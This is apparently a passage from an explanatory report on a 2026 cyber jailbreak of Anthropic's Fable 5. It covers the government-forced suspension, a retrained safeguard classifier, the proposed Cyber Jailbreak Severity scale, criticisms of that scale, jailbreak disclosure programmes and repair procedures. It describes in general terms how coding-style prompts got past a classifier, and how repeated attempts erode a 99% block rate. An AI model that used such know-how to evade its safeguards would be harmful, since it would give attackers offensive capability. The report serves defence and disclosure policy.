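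Anthropic also objected to how the government acted. It supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall. CNAS reached a similar conclusion about the process but did not take Anthropic's side on the jailbreak's severity. It recommended that the government set up a standing procedure for jailbreak reports.

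### The retrained classifier

Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

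According to Anthropic, the new classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The few attempts that get through may still draw some information from the model, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the old safeguards were already strong when the government forced the model offline.

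A 99% block rate is less reassuring against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

The attacker would also trigger about 99 flags, so the protection depends partly on whether anyone notices them. The figure applies to one technique and doesn't show how the classifier handles a different framing of the same work.

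Anthropic acknowledged that the repair also made Fable 5 flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but it didn't publish a rate. Some increase was likely because the reported prompts closely resembled legitimate ones. Willison quoted a commentary arguing that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that nobody can remove the capability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. The classifier didn't change the chat model's abilities, but programmers whose requests were sent to Opus 4.8 instead still lost the better model's help.

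*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards also held in tests that Timm and colleagues ran in July, after this repair.

### A scale for severity

During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic already distinguished between universal jailbreaks, narrow harmful ones that unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and minor ones that reach only into the safety margin. It then began drafting a finer scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. CJS scores a jailbreak on four axes.

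| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
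| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models an attack requires | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success within a try or two |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, kept confidential | Already public |

The scale separates skill in hacking from skill in prompting. A jailbreak might take an expert in language models weeks to reproduce but give even professional hackers new abilities, so it would score high for capability gain and low for ease. The capability gain is lower if the model produces many outputs and only an expert can pick out the ones that work, because the attacker still needs the expertise.

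The four scores add up to one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives one of Anthropic's examples from each end of the scale. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless, tutorial-style example of a database attack is CJS-0.

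Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think it is too low for the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it, for example, because an output is particularly dangerous, the weakness will take a long time to repair, or combining the jailbreak with other known ones makes the risk much worse.

### The same output in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. Researchers at Alibaba discovered it on 24 November 2021, according to IBM's *What is the Log4j vulnerability?*, and it scored 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws.

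Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell. Two versions of the example are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find the flaw, so the jailbreak gives an attacker a dangerous new capability. A third version is set today, when the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The capability gain is zero, so the calculation stops at CJS-0, although the model's output is essentially the same.

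The 2021 case also shows why assessors need to be able to raise a level. A technique that could find only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth because it works on a single vulnerability, yet that vulnerability gave attackers a way into a huge number of systems. Anthropic says a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software is one of the dangerous outputs that could justify a higher level.

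The rule against lowering a level stops a developer from explaining away an inconvenient result after calculating it, but the developer can still choose low scores in the first place. The score for capability gain matters most because a zero there overrides everything else. If Anthropic is right that the weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the report would be at or near the bottom of the scale. The government could challenge that by asking an independent laboratory to repeat the comparison, which would be more useful than arguing about whether the bypass was "narrow".

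Grading a jailbreak against other available tools means that a serious jailbreak can become a minor one when a competitor releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards. The lower grade is a reasonable estimate of how much additional harm the jailbreak allows, but it also gives the developer of the better-protected model less reason to fix the jailbreak.

### Criticism and a broader proposal

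CNAS proposed its own four axes on 26 June, a few days before Anthropic published its outline. Three of them, universality, unlocks and diffusion, largely overlap with breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task carried out by an agent. Anthropic's draft doesn't score depth separately. It probably should, because an attacker who wants an agent to break into a network needs the jailbreak to keep working through many steps.

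Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* criticises the scale for leaving out where the model is deployed. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. The article warns that organisations made this mistake with CVSS when they used its scores to decide what to fix first without checking whether attackers were exploiting a flaw or could reach it. The US government has since replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for its agencies with a framework that takes such circumstances into account.

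A developer can't know what every customer has connected to its model, so it can't put all of this into one score. It can publish a score for the jailbreak itself and leave customers to assess their own exposure, but Resilient Cyber expects most customers won't make that assessment.

Resilient Cyber would also prefer an independent body to own the scale, such as the software security organisation OWASP, which was already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the CJS scale but object to developers grading their own failures, since a developer that advertises its resistance to attack has a motive to play down a successful one. They want detailed public criteria and appeals to an independent expert.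 A developer that overrode the expert would need its leaders' approval, and published statistics would include the override.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). A shared system would make companies less likely to use incompatible scales. But the forum's members develop the models being assessed, so the objection about independence remains.

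### Where people can report a jailbreak

A scale is useful only if reports reach someone who can apply it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks as of August 2026. Both ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to apply for admission and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement prohibited participants from discussing even repaired jailbreaks without permission.

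Other developers offered less. Google directed people to reporting tools in its products, where they could report a bad answer but not describe a jailbreak method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, launched on the platform HackerOne after the suspension, is much more open than its programme for weapons. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and can also report it to other developers whose models are affected. But the programme doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made it more open because of government pressure.

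Secrecy is useful before a repair because attackers can use a published jailbreak immediately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would take in reports, grade them and notify every affected developer at once. Researchers could publish after a limited period. CERT/CC, a coordination centre founded in 1988, already does this for software flaws, and FLARE-AI, a tool university researchers released in July 2026, sends it AI reports. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a similar process within government.

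### From a report to a repair

Anthropic is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. A report needs to include the exact prompts, the answers, the model version and the number of attempts, or staff will waste time reconstructing them.

Staff then try to reproduce the jailbreak. They should run it several times and check in the logs which model wrote each answer, especially in a product with fallback. In its reply to Pliny, for example, Anthropic said that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the answers. If the jailbreak works, staff try variants to find out how far it extends, and run the same task on other public models to measure the capability gain. CNAS recommends both tests.

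The grade determines how fast the developer acts. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. CNAS lists possible responses, including issuing a patch, limiting access to verified users and withdrawing the model. A developer can also lower the threshold for the affected subject while it prepares a proper repair.

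For that repair, the developer retrains the reviewer on many versions of the attack, not just the reported prompt. The training data also needs harmless requests in the same style, or the reviewer may learn to flag the style itself, as Qwen3Guard did in Karne's experiment. Google argues that jailbreaks need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" to fix, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class from a few examples. Anthropic's repair in June took less than three weeks, but it addressed one technique, and the company had its best model offline.

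Before release, the developer should run the old and new reviewers on the same harmless traffic and read the requests only the new one flags. After a repair like the one in June, the developer should focus on code reviews and bug fixes, because they most resemble the prompts the reviewer has just learned to block. The developer must also rerun its older attacks.

Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing. Officials and the company should then be less likely to reach opposite conclusions about a report that only one of them has studied.

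### Searching stored conversations

Once staff understand a jailbreak, they can search stored conversations to see whether anyone else has used it. Anthropic was using "more powerful offline classifiers" for this kind of work in 2025. These can be slower than a live reviewer because no user is waiting for a reply. Their results can identify accounts to ban and supply real attacks for retraining.

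The developer can search only as far back as its records go. With Anthropic's 30-day retention, if someone reports a jailbreak six weeks after first using it, the records of its early use may be gone. Longer retention would help, but the developer would then hold more private conversations, nearly all of them from people who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic said in its statement of 12 June that the 30-day rule "carries real costs for us with customers". It has no records to search for customers currently exempt from the rule.

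Fable 5.1 also changed what Anthropic has to treat as a failure, because its users are allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. That was the main thing Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June.
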